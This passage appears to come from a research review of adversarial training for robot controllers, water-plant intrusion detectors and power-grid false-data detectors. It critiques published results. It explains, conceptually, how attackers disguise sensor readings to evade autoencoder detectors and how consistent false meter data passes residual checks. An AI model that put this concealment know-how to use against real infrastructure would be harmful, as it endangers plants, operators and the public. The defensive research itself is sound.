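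The success of adversarial training may depend more on the initial controller than these studies suggest. Shi, Zhang and Lee, each with colleagues, all got their improvements by fine-tuning controllers that already worked. A robot that can't yet walk has little to learn from an attacker that makes it fall sooner. Pinto and colleagues succeeded in training controllers from scratch, but on simpler simulated robots.

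The number of attacks during training also matters. Zhang and colleagues compared their selective attacker with one that attacked at every step. As the permitted disturbances grew, training against the constant attacker made the robot perform worse in undisturbed conditions than domain randomisation did. Training against the selective attacker caused a smaller decline. But when λ was very high, the attacker rarely attacked and the controller gained little. Shi and colleagues limited learned attacks to a small share of training because too many could make the robot overcautious.

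Tests on hardware make the positive results more convincing but don't show what caused them. Pinto, Vinitsky, Lee, Bortolussi and their colleagues worked only in simulation, so we don't know whether the failures in their simulations would have occurred on real robots.

### Newer comparisons and an alternative

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 robust training methods, including the one from Pinto and colleagues, with six standard methods under 220 simulated disturbances. On a scale where 0 and 100 correspond to fixed reference scores for each task, the robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones at the mildest of four levels of disturbance and 5.1 points higher at the harshest. Both groups did worse as the disturbances grew, and robust training helped least at the harshest level.

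A method's intended purpose was a poor predictor of which disturbances it handled best. A version of domain randomisation did best when the robot's physics changed or its commands arrived late. A method trained against altered observations, as some of the game-playing policies were, did best when either observations or commands were disturbed. When Chen and colleagues combined several disturbances, the strongest methods they had found scored less than half what they did in normal conditions.

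A controller can also score highly while moving dangerously. In a simulated drawer-opening task, a controller trained with domain randomisation reached 99.6% of the reference performance but exceeded the joint-strain limit in every run. A method that penalised uncertain safety outcomes performed equally well and stayed within the limit in 84% of runs.

A controller may not need to prepare for every possible push if it can measure the one it is experiencing. *ADAPT* (2026) describes a humanoid controller that estimates outside forces and uses the estimate to choose its movements. In the wind example, the robot could detect the wind's direction and lean accordingly. In simulation, the controller walked better than the same controller without the estimate, even under stronger disturbances than those in training. On a real robot, it also better resisted an operator's pushes to the torso and shoulder.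 The comparison didn't include an adversarially trained controller, so it doesn't show whether estimating forces works better than adversarial training.

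## Intrusion detectors in water plants

An intrusion detector in a water plant reads sensor values, pump states and valve positions, and raises an alarm when they look like the result of an attack. Its errors affect the plant through the operators, who get no warning when it misses an attack and stop paying attention when it raises too many false alarms.

### How an autoencoder recognises an attack

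Few plants have recordings of attacks, but every plant can record its normal operation. Many detectors therefore learn from normal data alone and treat anything unfamiliar as suspicious. A common choice is an autoencoder, a neural network in two parts. The encoder compresses a reading x, which lists all the plant's values at one moment, into a shorter list of numbers. The decoder then tries to rebuild the full reading from the short list. Training minimises the reconstruction error on normal readings:

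error(x) = ‖x − Dec(Enc(x))‖²

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments* (Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci, 2024) tests an autoencoder that compresses 51 values into 18. The network can't store every value separately, so it has to learn how the values depend on one another. It reconstructs a reading poorly when the reading breaks those relationships, and the detector raises an alarm if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

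Suppose three sensors along a pipe normally show the same flow. The encoder can store their average, and the decoder can repeat it three times. A reading of (8, 8, 8) comes back unchanged, so its error is zero. If an attacker changes the third value to 2, the average is 6, the decoder returns (6, 6, 6), and the error is 2² + 2² + 4² = 24. The change can be detected from this higher error, so the network doesn't need examples of attacks.

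These relationships also make it hard to hide an attack by replaying old readings. If the true flow is 2 and the attacker replays an old value of 8 on only two sensors, the detector receives (8, 8, 2) and the error is again 24. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) found that replay increased the number of alarms when the attacker could alter less than 95% of the values.

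But an attacker with limited access can still succeed. Erba and colleagues designed two attacks that altered only some sensors and preserved the relationships among them. These attacks worked against autoencoders and two other kinds of neural detector, and the researchers demonstrated them in real time on an industrial testbed. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019), Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues limited how many values the attacker could change and still hid a range of real attacks from a detector that follows readings over time.

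### Two sources of water data

Most of the experiments below use one of two public datasets. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) comes from a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The plant purifies about five gallons of water a minute in six stages. Researchers ran it normally for seven days and then launched 36 attacks meant to overflow or drain tanks, burst pipes or stop the filters.

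BATADAL, the Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms, began as a competition. Its data come from a simulated network that distributes water to a town.

| | SWaT | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Real treatment plant | Simulated distribution network |
| Normal operation | 7 days | 1 year |
| Attacks | 36 | 7 for development, 7 for testing |
| Time between readings | 1 second | About 1 hour |
| Share of readings during attacks | About 12% | About 10% in the development set |

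The datasets contain many readings but few separate attacks. The 407 attack readings in BATADAL's test data come from seven attacks, which last 58 hours on average. Readings from the same attack resemble one another, so a detector that handles one unusual attack badly can miss dozens of readings.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

Two scores describe a detector's errors. Recall is the share of attack readings that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged readings that really come from an attack. The F1 score combines them:

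F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more attacks but also flags more normal readings, so one kind of error usually rises as the other falls.

Detectors miss many attack readings even when the attacker isn't trying to deceive them. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) trained 11 detectors on normal SWaT data. The detectors missed between 14% and 42% of attack readings, and the autoencoder missed 20%.

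Benchmark scores understate the problem of false alarms, because attacks are much rarer in practice than in the datasets. *FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for industrial intrusion detectors, tested a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model, on SWaT. The classifier had 84% accuracy, 85% recall and 43% precision. Those scores imply that it flagged about 16% of normal readings, which is almost four hours of false alarms a day. If a real plant were under attack for one hour a year, the same detector would flag 51 minutes of that hour and about 1,380 hours of normal operation.

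Operators who face many false alarms may miss or dismiss a genuine one, a problem known as alarm fatigue. An attacker can cause alarm fatigue by altering normal readings until the detector flags them. Ghosh and colleagues therefore count flooding operators with false alarms as a possible goal for an attacker, along with hiding an attack. Even a correct alarm helps only if operators have a safe way to respond.

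### Adversarial training without attack data

Adversarial training for an image classifier alters a picture of a stop sign and keeps the label "stop sign". A detector that learns only from normal data has no attack readings to alter in this way. Flatscher and colleagues instead altered normal readings. With X as a normal reading and X* as its altered version, they minimised:

‖X − Dec(Enc(X*))‖² + λ ‖Enc(X*) − Enc(X)‖²

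The first term trains the network to rebuild the original reading from the altered one. In the pipe example, the network might receive (8, 8, 7.5) and learn to return (8, 8, 8). The second term, with a weight λ of 0.091, trains the encoder to compress the original and altered readings into nearly the same list.

During training, PGD alters normal readings to raise their reconstruction error, which makes them look suspicious. In the attack that matters most, an intruder does the opposite, lowering the error of an attack reading so that it looks normal. The training therefore prepares the detector directly for induced false alarms but only indirectly for concealment. The indirect benefit depends on the network learning to rebuild something normal from any input, so that an attack reading always differs from its reconstruction.

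The target in the first term matters because a network that learned to rebuild X* instead of X would learn to accept altered readings as normal. Ozbek and colleagues measured the effect of a similar mistake by adding attack readings to SWaT's normal training data, as might happen if someone labelled an archive carelessly. Attack readings equal to 1% of the normal data cut a sequence autoencoder's F1 score from 0.88 to 0.44. A simpler autoencoder's score fell more gradually, to 0.57 at 10%. Random noise added to some of the normal readings had little effect on any detector, so altered training data is not harmful in itself.

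### A detector that needed larger changes but stopped fewer

Flatscher and colleagues trained three versions of the same autoencoder on BATADAL, one with standard training, one with adversarial training, and one that learned to ignore small random noise. They then tried to disguise each of the 407 attack readings in the test data. The attacker knew everything about the detector and could change the permitted values by any amount. When the attacker could alter only some of the 51 values, they chose the most influential ones for each reading.

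The table compares the first two versions. "Still detected" is the share of attack readings that the attacker could not disguise. "Average change", which the researchers call hardness of evasion, is the average size of the smallest change that disguises a reading, divided by the number of values the attacker can alter.

| Values the attacker can alter | Still detected, standard | Still detected, adversarial | Average change, standard | Average change, adversarial |
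|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 22.7% | 18.3% | 0.0123 | 0.0215 |
| 37 | 24.7% | 18.8% | 0.0114 | 0.0082 |
| 25 | 26.7% | 22.5% | 0.0069 | 0.0107 |
| 13 | 42.1% | 44.3% | 0.0018 | 0.0210 |
| 1 | 60.9% | 58.2% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The adversarially trained detector stopped fewer attacks in four of the five settings (51, 37, 25 and 1 alterable values) and more in the fifth (13 values), although the paper's conclusion says it stopped fewer in three. The attacker needed larger changes on average with 51, 25 and 13 alterable values, and smaller ones with 37 and 1.

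The disagreement is possible because a reading that the attacker can't disguise has no smallest successful change, so it presumably drops out of the average. For example, suppose the attacker can disguise seven of ten attack readings from the standard detector, and each needs a change of size 1. The new detector treats those seven the same way, but the attacker can now disguise an eighth with a change of size 5. The average rises from 1 to 12/8 = 1.5, which makes the new detector look harder to fool, even though it stops two attacks instead of three.

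This effect probably doesn't explain the whole rise in the first row. If it did, the newly disguised readings would have needed changes about 15 times the original average. More likely, some of the readings that the attacker could already disguise also became harder to disguise.

The best measure depends on what limits the attacker. If another check rejects large changes, it helps when the detector forces the attacker to make larger ones. If attackers can report any value from the sensors they control, the number of attacks that remain visible matters more. Reporting the share of readings detected at several fixed limits would cover both cases and avoid the problem with the average.

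In the last row, the average change is under a hundred-millionth, so the attacker hid almost nothing by altering a single value. Nearly all the readings counted as disguised must already have been below the alarm threshold. The standard detector therefore caught about 61% of attack readings before any disguise, and the adversarially trained one about 58%. This gap of 2.7 points accounts for more than half of the 4.4-point gap in the first row.

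The gap in the first row is also small, about 18 hourly readings, so a single attack could account for all of it. Flatscher and colleagues report no repeated training runs, which would have shown how much the results vary by chance. On unaltered data, the detectors' F1 scores were 0.668 with standard training and 0.678 with adversarial training, a difference the researchers attribute to chance.

Adversarial training may have helped so little because the attacks used in training were weak. When an attacker could alter all 51 values, disguising a reading from the standard detector took a total change of about 0.63. In training, each PGD step moved a value by only 0.0000007, so a change that large would have taken more than 100,000 steps. The network probably never trained on changes as large as those in the test.

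Training on random noise did no better overall. The noise-trained detector stopped slightly more attacks than the standard one when the attacker could alter a single value, but fewer in the other four settings. Flatscher and colleagues argue that both methods clearly help when the attacker can alter few values, which they consider the realistic case. Their count of detected readings doesn't support this. With one value altered, adversarial training lowered detection by 2.7 points and noise training raised it by 0.4. Adversarial training did raise detection by 2.2 points with 13 values, but noise training lowered it by 3.0.

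### Small shifts that follow the plant's patterns

Ghosh and colleagues tested 14 detectors, two of them adversarially trained versions of others in the set. Their attacker doesn't know how a detector works and can only see whether it raises an alarm. The attack, CorrShift, follows several rules that keep the readings plausible:

- no sensor value moves by more than 1% of that sensor's range
- values that normally rise and fall together also move together in the attack
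- the shift stays constant over a stretch of readings, so nothing jumps suddenly
- on/off states of pumps and valves stay as they are

The attack is meant to make the detector miss attack readings and flag normal ones. The table shows some of the results. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Detector and data | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Attack readings caught, attacked | Normal readings flagged, attacked |
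|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, SWaT | 84.4% | 50.2% | 0% | 43% |
| The same, adversarially trained | 84.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Decision tree, BATADAL | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0% | Almost 100% |
| The same, adversarially trained | 67.1% | 26.3% | 37% | 75% |
| Convolutional network, SWaT | 99.7% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Support vector machine, SWaT | 96.0% | 12.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Neural network with smoothed inputs, SWaT | 97.8% | 67.4% | 98% | 37% |

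After adversarial training, the naive Bayes detector's robustness fell from 50.2% to zero, entirely because false alarms rose from 43% of normal readings to all of them. Both versions missed every attack reading, so an intruder who only wanted to hide would have done equally well against either. Operators would probably switch off a detector that constantly raised alarms during normal operation, which would also help an intruder.

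The decision tree improved on both measures, but not enough to be useful. Under attack, the adversarially trained version flagged 37% of attack readings and 75% of normal ones, so an alarm was evidence against an attack.

These two pairs can't show whether adversarial training generally helps detectors, because they use different models and data, and neither model is a neural network. Ghosh and colleagues list the same model settings for the versions with and without adversarial training. They don't say, in the paper or its appendix, which attack produced the training examples, how large the changes were, or how many altered readings they added. If that attack differed from the one used in testing, the naive Bayes result could be another case of overfitting to the training attack.

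The naive Bayes result is also odd because both versions have the same accuracy, precision and recall on unaltered data, to every published digit. Training on different data would normally change at least one of those figures slightly. Two versions that behaved identically on almost 450,000 unaltered readings would also be unlikely to differ so much after a shift of at most 1%. Without the training details, readers can't tell whether the matching figures are a coincidence, an effect of the method or a reporting error.

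Two standard-trained detectors seemed to resist the attack better than the rest. One was a support vector machine, which separates normal from attack readings with a boundary. Ghosh and colleagues say it kept some robustness, but its scores show that it flagged every reading as an attack. The other, a neural network with smoothed inputs, caught 98% of attack readings but also flagged 37% of normal ones. The researchers suggest that smoothing the data over time dampened the attacker's shifts, but they didn't test the same network without smoothing.

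They also tested whether readings altered to fool one detector would fool another. With CorrShift, the success rate was between 74% and 96% for three pairs of detectors, but only 12.14% for the fourth. They take the low figure as a sign that attacks don't carry over between detectors that treat time differently, and recommend using a mix of such detectors. But 12.14% is also the share of attack readings in the SWaT data they used. The success rate would be exactly that if the second detector had flagged nothing at all, which is the best possible result for an intruder who wants to hide.

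### Training on altered attack readings

Detectors that learn from examples of attacks can use the more familiar form of adversarial training, which alters attack readings but keeps the label "attack". Ghosh and colleagues cite *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems* (Anthi, Williams and colleagues, 2020) as an earlier attempt to make detectors more resilient in this way. The study tested decision trees and random forests (which combine many decision trees) on data from a power grid, so it offers little direct evidence about water plants.

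Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, applied the method to SWaT. They created 112,480 new examples by taking attack readings and changing the values that most influenced a neural network's output. They trained three kinds of detector on these examples and 410,400 normal readings, then tested the detectors on SWaT's original attack-period data, which contained 53,900 attack readings and 396,019 normal ones.

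The main result is 95% accuracy on attack data not used in training. The best detector, which builds a series of decision trees that correct one another's errors, caught 34,060 attack readings, missed the other 37%, and raised no false alarms. The random forest labelled every reading as normal, so it caught no attacks, but its accuracy was still 88% because 88% of the readings were normal. A single decision tree caught between 46 and 31,973 attack readings, depending on the run.

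The paper's other scores are easy to misread because normal operation is the positive class. A recall of 1.0 means the detector recognised every normal reading, not every attack. The "false positive rate" of 0.37 is the share of attack readings the detector missed.

The best detector raised no false alarms, which would be valuable to operators. Its F1 score for attacks works out at about 0.77, compared with 0.87 for the autoencoder that Ozbek and colleagues trained on normal SWaT data. The comparison is rough because the two studies divided the data differently, but it doesn't suggest that the altered examples gave the detector an advantage.

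The test by Mustafa and colleagues doesn't measure resistance to unfamiliar or disguised attacks. Although they didn't train the detectors on the original attack readings, they made the training examples by altering readings from the same 36 attacks they used in the test. A detector could therefore do well by recognising attacks it had already seen in slightly altered form. They also didn't attack the finished detectors or train comparable ones without the altered examples. Their results show that some detectors can learn to recognise the original attacks from altered data, which could help a plant with few attack recordings.

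### Adding new attacks as the detector improves

A detector can also keep learning from attacks that it misses. *Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (Hu, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes Evo-Defender, a system that does this automatically. One part searches for varied attacks that push the equipment towards unsafe states, and the other is a neural network that detects attacks. Whenever the network misses an attack or raises a false alarm, the system retrains it on the readings it got wrong.

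This differs from adversarial training for images because the search changes how the equipment behaves as well as the numbers the detector receives, and each new attack produces a new sequence of physical states. It is closer to the alternating training used for Go programs and robots. Hu and colleagues tested it on a simulated chemical plant and a real robot arm that stacks plastic blocks, so their results may not carry over to water plants.

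Continued training can make a network forget earlier attacks. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues kept representative older readings and mixed them into each round of training. They also penalised the network for doing much better on one class than the other, and periodically reset neurons that had stopped contributing. In the chemical plant, the full system reached their target after 68 recordings, while retraining without these three measures took 224.

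The table shows results on attacks the detector had not seen in training. The comparison detector, an LSTM network, predicts the next readings and raises an alarm when the actual readings differ. It did best overall among three existing designs.

| System | Detector | Attacks detected | Recordings with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | Evo-Defender | 89 of 103 | 7 of 103 |
| Chemical plant | LSTM | 103 of 103 | 36 of 103 |
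| Robot arm | Evo-Defender | 38 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Robot arm | LSTM | 14 of 44 | 0 of 44 |

On the robot arm, Evo-Defender was clearly better. In the chemical plant, it raised far fewer false alarms but missed 14 attacks that the LSTM caught. Operators might still prefer it, since the LSTM raised false alarms in more than a third of recordings, which would soon exhaust them. But an undetected attack on a chemical reactor could do far more harm than many false alarms. Hu and colleagues attribute the LSTM's false alarms to sensor drift, a gradual change in a sensor's readings as it ages. Evo-Defender had been trained on simulated drift.

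A detector can miss most of the data from an attack and still detect the attack. In the chemical plant, Evo-Defender flagged only 36% of the short segments of data that came from attacks, yet it detected 86% of the attacks. It raised an alarm only after 100 suspicious segments in a row, and most attacks eventually produced such a run. Flatscher and Ghosh scored individual readings, so a loss of a few points in their experiments might not mean that operators would miss more attacks. Conversely, a detector could flag most readings from one long attack and miss several short attacks completely.

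The attacks in this test were new but not adaptive. The same search program produced both the training and test attacks, and it ran without a detector to evade. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't cover everything an intelligent attacker might do. Flatscher and Ghosh did attack their finished detectors directly, and neither found that adversarial training made a detector dependable.

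## False measurements in power-grid monitoring

The detectors in water plants had to learn from recordings how sensor values depend on one another. Power-grid operators already know much of this, because the laws of electricity determine how power flows through a given set of lines. They use these laws to check their meters, but an attacker who knows the same laws can send false readings that pass the check. Working almost entirely in simulation, researchers have trained neural networks to catch such readings and tried to strengthen the networks with adversarial training.

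### How operators check their meters

A control centre works out the condition of the grid from meter readings, a process called state estimation. The unknowns are mainly the voltages at the grid's buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. In the simplest version, the readings z depend on the state x as follows:

z = Hx + noise

The matrix H has a row for each meter and a column for each unknown. Its entries depend on which lines are in service and on their electrical properties. There are more meters than unknowns, so operators can partly check the readings against one another. A computer finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates the residual z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimate predicts. If the residual exceeds a threshold, the operators treat some of the readings as bad.

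Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to get around this check. The attacker picks any error c in the state and adds Hc to the readings. The estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly what it was before the attack.

In the simplest example, two equally accurate meters measure the same quantity and both read 10. The best estimate is their average, 10, and both residuals are zero. If an attacker adds 1 to both readings, the estimate moves to 11 and the residuals are still zero. If the attacker adds 1 to only one reading, the estimate is 10.5 and the residuals are 0.5 and −0.5, which can trigger an alarm. The check misses an error shared by both meters because it only detects disagreement between them.

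On a simulated grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker usually needed to alter only 10 meters to put a chosen error into the estimate of one unknown. They acknowledged that the attacker must also know the grid's configuration, which is usually hard to obtain.

The equation above is a linear approximation called the DC model. The full AC model is nonlinear, but an attacker who knows it can do the same thing. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that moved one estimated voltage angle by 4° in a simulated 14-bus grid. The operator's test statistic averaged 43.6 both with and without the attack.

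### Training a detector to accept the attack

A neural network may still catch false readings that agree with one another if it has learned which states are usual. If the quantity in the two-meter example normally stays close to 10, two readings of 11 are suspicious.

Adversarial training can remove this advantage. Suppose training includes the normal reading (10, 10) and requires the network to label as "normal" every reading within ε = 1 of it on each meter. Those readings include (11, 11), so the network learns to accept the attack that the residual check misses.

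Adding the attack to the training data doesn't solve the problem. If (11, 11) is labeled "attack" and given the same budget ε, the network must classify every pair of readings between 10 and 11 as both normal and an attack, which is impossible. An ε below 0.5 removes the contradiction, but then the training covers only changes less than half as large as the attack.

The budget limits the size of a change but not its direction. Independent noise in two accurate meters rarely moves both by 1 in the same direction, but an attacker can do so deliberately. A detector should ignore the noise and respond to the shared shift, but adversarial training with a budget of 1 on each meter teaches it to ignore both.

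In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied this failure in image classifiers and called it excessive invariance, meaning that a model fails to respond to changes that matter. It must occur when a model is robust to changes up to size ε and some smaller change alters the input's true class. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) had already described the failure in several types of network.

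Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits until people read them as different digits. Changing 20 pixels could turn a 3 into a 5. They then tested a model that was proven to keep the original label on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. On 50 digits that a researcher had altered by hand within that limit, the model's labels matched people's only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even when the image had become a different digit.

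Adversarially trained networks had the same weakness. Among digits that people read differently after changes of up to 0.3, a standard network agreed with people on 33%, while a network adversarially trained against changes of that size agreed on none. That comparison covers at most a few dozen images, but the researchers also trained a series of networks and found that agreement with people fell as they trained against larger changes.

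A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding one that always matches human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task itself. In a grid, the residual is a partial substitute because it separates consistent changes from inconsistent ones. But consistent changes include both real changes in the grid and the attacks that Liu and colleagues described.

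### Defences borrowed from computer vision

Grid researchers have mostly trained detectors on altered attack readings instead of altered normal ones, which avoids teaching the detector to accept attacks. *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach and two other defences from computer vision on a simulated 118-bus grid with 186 readings.

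The attacker knew the detector's weights and the matrix H, and controlled more than m − n meters, where m is the number of readings and n the number of unknowns. An attacker with that many meters can always add an error that leaves the residual unchanged. In the two-meter example, m − n is 1, so the attacker needs both meters. The attack worked like PGD, except that after each step it adjusted the change to the readings to keep the residual the same, rather than to keep the change within a budget ε.

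The standard detector was 98.9% accurate on ordinary data, which included undisguised attacks. The table shows the share of disguised attacks caught by this detector and by an adversarially trained version. The ranges cover three step sizes for the attack.

| Meters under attack | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.9–3.9% | 5.9–15% |
| 80 | 10.9–18.9% | 43.1–47.2% |
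| 85 | 3.9–7.0% | 61.0–63.9% |
| 90 | 3.9–12.9% | 62.2–69.3% |

Li and colleagues' results for adversarial training are more favourable than their conclusion that it couldn't deal with these attacks. It helped in every test, often by more than 50 percentage points, and overall accuracy on ordinary data was still 96.5%. But the detector missed about a third of attacks in the best case and at least 85% in the worst.

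The attacks that still succeeded could also be much larger. With 90 meters under attack and the largest step size, the average size of the false data that got through rose from 178 to 1,496. This would suit an attacker who only wants to disrupt the estimate, but it would hinder one who wants a precise error, perhaps to shift an electricity price, because the changes that disguise the attack would be much larger than the intended error.

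Li and colleagues argued that methods from computer vision fit this task badly, partly because many of them assume that an attacker must keep changes too small for people to notice. People don't inspect 186 meter readings by eye. Defensive distillation, one of these methods, trains a second network on the first network's probabilities to make it less sensitive to small changes. It caught less than half of the attacks in all but one test.

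Another approach trained a separate network to tell disguised inputs from ordinary ones. It failed because a disguised attack obeys the same physical equations as any other false reading, and the training never converged. Adversarial training also took about 650 seconds, compared with 10 for standard training, partly because every altered reading had to satisfy those equations.

One alternative to adversarial training is to insert zeros at random before and after the list of readings. With four zeros added to 186 readings, the readings can start in any of five positions, and the detector picks one at random each time. If a disguise works in only one position, the detector should catch the attack 80% of the time. In tests, detection under attack improved but didn't match this calculation, because some disguises worked in several positions.

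Detectors with padding were about 96% accurate on ordinary data, close to the adversarially trained detector, and caught about 95% of undisguised attacks. Li and colleagues report the detection rate for disguised attacks only in graphs. They acknowledge that an attacker could prepare a disguise for many positions at once, though this would take more effort and weaken the attack. They tested only attacks prepared for one position, so the padding is untested against the attacker most likely to defeat it. Sun and Li (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid*, describe a similar padding layer and report that it has little effect on ordinary performance.

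### A detection rate of zero

Adversarial training looks much worse in a later comparison by Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*. They trained detectors on FGSM attacks and on the stronger Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest change that fools a network, then tested them on simulated grids with 14, 30 and 118 buses. The detectors scored between 0.895 and 0.989 on ordinary data but caught no attacks from an adaptive attacker who knew their current settings.

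The zero is less informative than it looks because the attack algorithm starts with no upper limit on the disguise, and a large enough disguise can cancel the attack. In the two-meter example, an attacker who has added 1 to both readings can then subtract 0.9 from each, leaving a reading of (10.1, 10.1) that almost any useful detector would accept. The attack counts as undetected, although it has moved the estimate by only 0.1. A detector that forces attackers to weaken their attacks this much is effective.

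The relevant measure is therefore how much of the false estimate remains. Chen and colleagues calculate something similar when they test their own defence, but the comparison with adversarial training reports only detection rates and doesn't include an undefended detector. The comparison shows that adversarial training didn't stop a determined attacker from getting some reading accepted, but not whether the training limited the damage or increased it.

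Their own defence changes the grid as well as the detector. Devices on some transmission lines adjust the lines' reactance, which affects how power divides between the lines. This changes H, so an attacker who still uses the old H leaves a residual. Suppose the second meter in the example now reads twice the quantity, so normal readings are 10 and 20. If the attacker still adds 1 to both, the readings become 11 and 21. The best estimate is then 10.6, and the residuals are 0.4 and −0.2 instead of zero.

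The operator then retrains the detector for the new H and makes ten varied copies, which vote. With just one of the copies adversarially trained, this method caught over 99% of attacks on the 14-bus grid and raised generation costs by 0.1%. Without changes to the lines, the ten copies caught 94.2% of attacks when six were adversarially trained. Detection rose with the number of adversarially trained copies up to about six, so the training did help as part of a group.

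These results come from an easier test than the one that produced the zeros. The attacker knew only the original detector and the old H, while the attacker facing a single adversarially trained detector knew its latest settings. The high detection rate therefore depends on operators changing the lines before an attacker learns the new configuration. Chen and colleagues argue that operators can do this, and cite earlier research suggesting that changes every few hours would be enough.

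### Do physical limits help the defender?

Adversarial training might be easier for a power grid than for images, because false meter readings must be physically consistent with one another to pass the residual check. The 14-bus AC simulation of Hoque and colleagues has 72 measurements but only 27 unknowns, so an attacker who wants to remain undetected can choose only 27 values independently instead of 72. This smaller set of possible attacks should be easier to cover in training.

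The evidence supports part of this argument. Training on physically possible attacks helped Hoque and colleagues' 14-bus detector, a random forest that takes the measurements themselves as input. Their attacker tried many state errors c, kept the one that the detector rated least suspicious, and repeated the search from there for eight generations. The attacker also had to keep a meaningful error in a chosen part of the state, so it couldn't evade detection by cancelling the attack.

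This attack reduced the share of attacks the detector caught to 26%. After the researchers added physically possible attacks to the training data, including some that had fooled the detector, the share rose to 53%. They report that this worked better than ordinary adversarial training, though it also lowered the average F1 score on ordinary data from 0.89 to 0.84. They describe the recovery as applying to a "retained set" of attacks. If those attacks came from a search against the original detector, a new search against the retrained one might find attacks that evade it more often.

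Even so, the physical limits didn't protect the detector. They exclude attacks that the residual check would have caught anyway and leave the ones that look most like real changes in the grid. Adversarial training also can't help when the detector's input contains no trace of the attack. Hoque and colleagues also trained detectors that received only the residuals and simulated network-traffic data. These caught at least 99% of careless changes to readings but only 6% to 7% of consistent ones, about the same as their false-alarm rate.

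A detector tested on recordings of real grid communications had the same limit. It read only the headers of network messages, and it caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports and 87% of attacks that replayed old messages. It caught only 11% of attacks that changed a reported value, because the headers don't contain the values.

Physical limits help against an attacker who knows only part of the grid. Hoque and colleagues gradually increased the attacker's knowledge and found that partial knowledge made attacks easier to catch, because the false readings were large and inconsistent with one another. The residual returned to its normal level only when the attacker had full knowledge. Tests that assume full knowledge may therefore exaggerate the danger from most intruders, although Li and colleagues point out that attackers on national power systems usually have considerable resources.

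Operators can also use physics without adversarial training. In the simulated 14-bus grid, normal states varied in only about six independent ways, even though each state contains 27 numbers. An error injected at one bus usually breaks this pattern. Hoque and colleagues compared a test for such breaks with a more common test that forecasts the next estimate and flags large deviations from the forecast. They set both tests to raise false alarms about 5% of the time, and the attacker introduced the error gradually. The table gives the share of attacks detected.

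| Growth of the error per step | 14 buses, forecast | 14 buses, pattern | 118 buses, forecast | 118 buses, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

The forecast misses sufficiently slow attacks because it treats them as part of the normal trend. The pattern test responds to the total error however slowly it builds up, but on the larger grid it missed about half of the slowest attacks. An attacker who coordinates false readings at many buses could also imitate the normal pattern. The pattern test makes attacks harder without requiring a detector to ignore anything, but the researchers didn't compare it with an adversarially trained detector on the same attacks.

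Results also depend on how researchers generate the attacks. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) reports that one detector missed about 96% of false data made with a multi-step gradient method but almost none of the data made with certain other generators. Adversarial training on data from those other generators could therefore leave the detector vulnerable to the gradient method.

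### When the lines or the load change

A grid's normal behaviour changes even without an attack. Operators take lines out of service for repairs, which changes H, and demand varies with the weather and the time of day.

In the two-meter example, suppose the true quantity is 10 in summer and 11 in winter. Two readings of 11 are a possible attack in July but normal in January. A detector trained only on summer data would raise false alarms all winter. Adversarial training with ε = 1 around the summer reading would prevent those alarms, but it would also make the detector miss the attack in July. Information about the season or the weather would let a detector respond correctly in both months, which a larger ε cannot do.

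There is little experimental evidence on this question. Chen and colleagues change the lines, but they retrain the detector each time and don't report how an adversarially trained detector would perform without retraining. Their method suits planned changes, because the operator can prepare the new detectors in advance, but a line can fail in a storm without warning. They also vary the demand at each bus between 80% and 120% of its usual level, but they do this in both training and testing, so the detector isn't tested on demand from an unfamiliar season.

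Hoque and colleagues provide limited evidence of how much changes over time could matter. They used recordings of real equipment under normal operation and five kinds of attack. When they mixed the recordings before dividing them into training and test data, their detector's average F1 score was 0.96. It fell to 0.88 on average when they trained on earlier data and tested on the next block, and to 0.80 when they tested on the final quarter. Four other kinds of model also did worse on later data.

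These recordings last only minutes, so they don't show seasonal changes, and the detectors in this comparison had standard training. Each kind of attack also came from a separate recording session, so a detector could score well by recognising the session instead of the attack. On the same recordings, adversarial training raised the score under the strongest attack from 0.34 to 0.55. But that attack changed the detector's inputs directly, in ways that a real intruder may not be able to, and the researchers don't report how the adversarially trained detector performed on later data.

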